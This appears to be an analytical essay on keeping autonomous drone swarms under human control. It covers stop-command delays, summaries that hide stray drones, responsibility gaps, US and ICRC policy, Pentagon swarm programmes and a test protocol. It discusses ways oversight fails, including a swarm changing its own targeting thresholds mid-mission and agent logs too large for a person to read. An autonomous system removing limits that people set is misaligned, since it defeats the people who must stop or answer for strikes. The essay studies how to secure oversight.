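If the screen shows the faster robot 300 metres from a crowd, the robot reaches the crowd 15 seconds after the moment shown, just as the operator decides to stop it. Quicker reactions help only a little, because even an instant decision would leave a total delay of 20 seconds, in which the robot travels 400 metres. Halving the communication delay in each direction would save twice as much distance as deciding instantly. The robot also needs another 50 metres to brake if it slows by 4 metres per second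 every second.

In a swarm, a stop order has to reach every robot. If the operator sends three copies and 20% of messages are lost, as assumed earlier, there is a 21% chance that at least one robot out of 30 misses all three. Sending five copies reduces this to about 1%, but the operator can't be sure that all the robots have stopped without a reply from each.

Designers can instead treat the regular "still here" message as permission to act, so that losing the link stops the robots. Suppose the message goes out once a second and permission lapses after five missed messages in a row. With the same losses, one of the 30 robots would stop by mistake about every two minutes. Allowing ten missed messages cuts false stops to about one every five days, but a drone flying at 20 metres a second could then travel 200 metres after the link fails.

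A stop command also has to give each robot something safe to do. A fixed-wing drone can't hover, so it has to circle, and one already diving at a target needs an empty place to crash.

### The one robot that a summary hides

A person can steer a swarm by the average position of its robots, but keeping it safe depends on what the worst robot is doing. If one drone in a swarm of 100 flies 300 metres past a boundary towards a hospital, the swarm's mean position shifts by only 3 metres. That shift is too small to matter for steering, which is why a mean and a spread worked well in the display experiments, but someone responsible for the hospital can't ignore the stray drone.

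A larger swarm has a steadier average but is more likely to contain a stray. If each drone independently has a 1% chance of crossing the boundary, at least one crosses in about 10% of missions with 10 drones and 63% of missions with 100. Reports from a few robots can be enough to tell a flock from a ring, but a random sample of 10 drones out of 100 includes a particular stray only 10% of the time.

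A summary meant for safety should include the extreme value as well as the average. The robots can find the swarm's smallest distance to the boundary with little communication if each passes on the smallest value it has measured or received. But a robot that misjudges its position reports a false distance, and a silent robot is left out of the result, so the summary also needs a count of the robots and some check on their positions, such as measurements by their neighbours.

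Summaries of people's conditions can hide the same kind of problem. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, reviews the ethics of using drone swarms in disaster response and warns against displays that hide uncertainty behind a single score or colour. One study in the review estimated people's heart rates from drones with an overall error of 14.3 beats a minute, and failed in a third of recordings. A rescuer who sees only an average accuracy can't tell which casualties the system failed to read. Longo recommends that tests count missed people, unusable readings and reversed priorities separately. One drone triage protocol uses a "violet" category where it would be unethical to declare someone dead from a distance, so the display shows that uncertainty.

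### Who answers for the swarm

After a swarm causes harm, its designers, commanders and operators can each blame someone else. Longo, following work by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, describes four responsibility gaps: nobody fairly deserves the blame, nobody can explain the decision, public bodies can't give citizens an explanation they owe them, or nobody was aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm. Good records help with the two gaps that concern explanation, but they come too late for the last one, which depends on the other three powers.

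Naming a human supervisor does not close these gaps. Longo adopts an account on which effective oversight requires the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. An operator who is 25 seconds behind a fast drone often lacks that power, and one who sees only the swarm's mean position lacks that information. Blaming such an operator creates what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the system takes the blame for failures elsewhere.

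The usual remedy is meaningful human control, which Longo defines by two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the swarm's behaviour to respond to relevant facts and to human reasons, including changed instructions. Tracing requires at least one responsible person or institution to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, its possible effects and their own part in producing them. Neither condition requires someone to steer every drone. In a disaster, a swarm could search and map by itself while people kept authority over rescue priorities, risks to responders and exceptional cases.

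Longo also argues that people can be responsible without continuous control if they can recognise relevant reasons, respond within their roles and answer for their actions later. The argument suits a rescue search fairly well, because the swarm can often search a missed area again, but it is much less convincing for a strike, which a later review cannot undo.

The review's most practical suggestion is to assign duties by role. Engineers would be responsible for displays that show uncertainty accurately, operators for monitoring and intervening, commanders for objectives and the decision to deploy, and organisations for training and procedures. Logs would record the reasons available at the time as well as the outcome, so that reviewers could distinguish between overload, rule-breaking and reasonable disagreement about the rules. Longo calls the proposals working hypotheses, and the review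 does not test whether they improve oversight.

### What US policy requires

The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department's summary lists other requirements, including that weapons perform reliably under realistic conditions. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) reported that a White House memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

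The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone activates it. It counts as operator-supervised if an operator can watch and step in. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

One approval can therefore cover a whole group, and Just Security describes how this could go wrong. A brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It's unclear whether the approval still covers tanks the swarm then finds one by one. At 40 kilometres an hour, a tank could be anywhere within about 13 kilometres of where the aircraft saw it. That is an area of up to 560 square kilometres, which may contain other vehicles. An approval with a boundary and an expiry time would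 at least make clear when the swarm needs new approval.

The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so a swarm that only finds targets for others to strike may fall outside it. It also doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls the word "a flexible term", with no single level of judgement that suits every case. Human Rights Watch (2023) described the revision as a missed opportunity to clear up this ambiguity. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the Pentagon defended the directive as intended to set requirements, not to prohibit any particular weapon.

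According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Kelly introduced a separate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. But making a commander legally responsible for a swarm doesn't ensure that anyone can stop it.

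Just Security raises a related problem with software agents. It's unclear how the directive would classify AI systems that plan and carry out actions in several steps as teammates to commanders, which the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare". Agents on a server can log every message and action without a radio link, so events are much easier to reconstruct than with a robot swarm. Live oversight is still hard, because a person can't read faster as the log grows. If 100 agents each act every ten seconds, they produce 36,000 entries an hour, and a person who spends five seconds on each can read 720 of them, or 2%.

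### How much control a strike needs

People who consider limits and testing sufficient can argue that these safeguards work even when an enemy jams the link. A live link can also reveal where the swarm is, and if it is slow, the swarm may travel another half a kilometre before a stop order arrives. A commander who has chosen the area, the duration and the type of target has already exercised judgement, without having to decide in five seconds. The idea dates back at least to the early 1990s, when Israel's Harpy drone could find and attack radar emitters by itself. According to Just Security, the US told the UN in 2016 that it had deliberately left its standard vague because the right level of judgement depends on where the weapon operates.

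Testing is the weak point in this argument. Three hundred independent flights without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At 1%, a swarm of 100 would still average one failure per mission. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 flights without a failure, in conditions that match the mission. Drones flying together don't count as independent tests, because one drone's failure can cause another's.

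Others argue that a person has to judge individual uses of force and be able to stop them, because the facts can change after someone sets the limits. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A fighter may also surrender or be wounded. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* explains that an autonomous weapon strikes when what its sensors detect matches a general target profile, so its user does not choose the specific target or even know what it is. Requiring approval for each strike returns that choice to a person.

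Requiring a person to approve each strike would slow the swarm. If 30 drones find targets at once and each decision takes 30 seconds, the last drone waits 15 minutes. At 2 seconds per decision the wait falls to a minute, but the operator can hardly examine anything. Longo cites a warning that such requirements can encourage "rubber-stamping" and shift responsibility from institutions to frontline staff. Avoiding this would require drones to hold fire until approved, so the swarm could strike no faster than people could judge. Supporters of the requirement would have to accept losing much of a swarm's military advantage.

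The argument for prohibition starts from cases where interactions between the robots make a swarm too unpredictable to limit reliably beforehand, and the link is too slow for a person to approve or stop a strike. The person can then only reconstruct the attack afterwards, which is too late to protect anyone from it.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports banning weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which the latter would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law, including by killing people who are wounded or surrendering. It would allow other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. An ICRC position paper (2026) adds limits on duration,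 area and scale, and calls for effective supervision, timely intervention and deactivation. The ICRC's position therefore draws on all three arguments.

A ban would be difficult to enforce, because the same drone could be allowed or banned depending on how it is set up. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves but leave the final decision to strike to an operator. A change in software or procedure could remove that step without changing the drone's appearance, so inspectors would need access to software and mission records. This objection is practical and doesn't show that a person could control the weapons a ban would cover.

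States have not agreed on an answer. The latest UN talks, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva, ended on 21 November 2026. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces two accounts of the outcome. Swissinfo reported that nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate a binding ban on weapons that can kill without a final human order, but that the US and others opposed a mandate for such negotiations. Switzerland's foreign ministry welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate these weapons. Both accounts can be true, because states can draft a text without agreeing to make it binding.

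Stanciuc (2026) says in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that talks will continue until 2028 and that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Three days after the conference, Spoljaric (2026) argued in *ICRC president*, a statement to the UN Security Council, that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control".

### Minimal intervention and meaningful command

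In March 2026, the Pentagon asked companies for drone swarms that would need "minimal operator intervention" but remain under "meaningful human command". According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'*, the Pentagon planned quarterly tests under the programme, called Swarm Forge, and aimed to have approved swarms ready for military units within 90 days.

The two phrases can be consistent if "intervention" means steering and "command" means choosing goals, limits and targets. But the solicitation also calls for "end-to-end autonomous completion" of missions, including "Find, Fix, Finish" targeting missions. If "finish" includes a strike that nobody approves, the commander can control it only through limits set beforehand and perhaps a stop order, which jamming could block. If someone approves every strike, a mission with many targets requires many interventions.

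The solicitation also asks for "in-field learning", which would adjust confidence thresholds and target types during missions. Suppose the software mistakes 1% of civilian lorries for military ones at the tested threshold, and 5% at a lower one. A swarm that passes 200 civilian lorries would then misidentify 10 instead of 2. It isn't clear from DefenseScoop's account who would approve such a change. An operator who approves it is exercising command, but if the swarm changes the threshold by itself, it removes a limit that a person had set, and the earlier test results no longer apply.

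The first event required at least four drones to operate at the same time. A successful test with four would provide little evidence about a swarm of 100, which has 4,950 pairs of drones that can interfere with each other.

Shield AI describes its Hivemind software in similar terms. The company says the Pentagon selected Hivemind for LUCAS, a one-way attack drone. In a press release quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone*, it promises drones that can "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention", with one operator commanding the swarm. Breaking Defense's *Shield AI tapped to integrate autonomous software on LUCAS drone* adds that one person will control any decision to strike. If so, the drones would decide independently how to move and coordinate, and the weapon could count as semi-autonomous.

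Both articles rely on an announcement in which Shield AI promised a demonstration in the autumn, so they are evidence of what the company intends, not of how the system performs. The company also promises to shorten the time from detection to action, which would leave less time to catch a mistake. To judge the operator's control, an outsider would need to know how many strikes one approval can cover, how late the operator can cancel, and what a drone does if the link fails after approval.

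### Evidence that both conditions are met

A low number of interventions can mean that nothing went wrong, or that the operator couldn't see what did. A convincing test would therefore measure intervention and control in the same missions:

1. Plant mistakes that the operator doesn't expect, such as a civilian vehicle with a military label, a target that surrenders or a drone outside its boundary. Count how many the operator stops in time. If the operator stops 18 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%, so the test needs many more than 20.
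2. Run the same missions without an operator. If the results are just as good, the operator may be adding little. If the operator approves nearly everything, including the planted mistakes, the approval is a formality.
3. Change the instructions partway through, for example by adding a school to the protected places. Measure how long it takes every drone to comply and how far each travels first.
4. Slow the link and then cut it at the worst moments, such as just after the operator approves a strike. The drones should do what the commander was told to expect.
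5. Count interventions by support staff too. A swarm that needs one operator and five people fixing exceptions doesn't meet the first condition.
6. Give the records to investigators who did not build or operate the swarm. For each strike, they should be able to establish who approved it, what that person could see and whether there was still time to stop it.
7. Repeat the tests with the largest swarm that commanders plan to use, and again after any change to the software or its thresholds.
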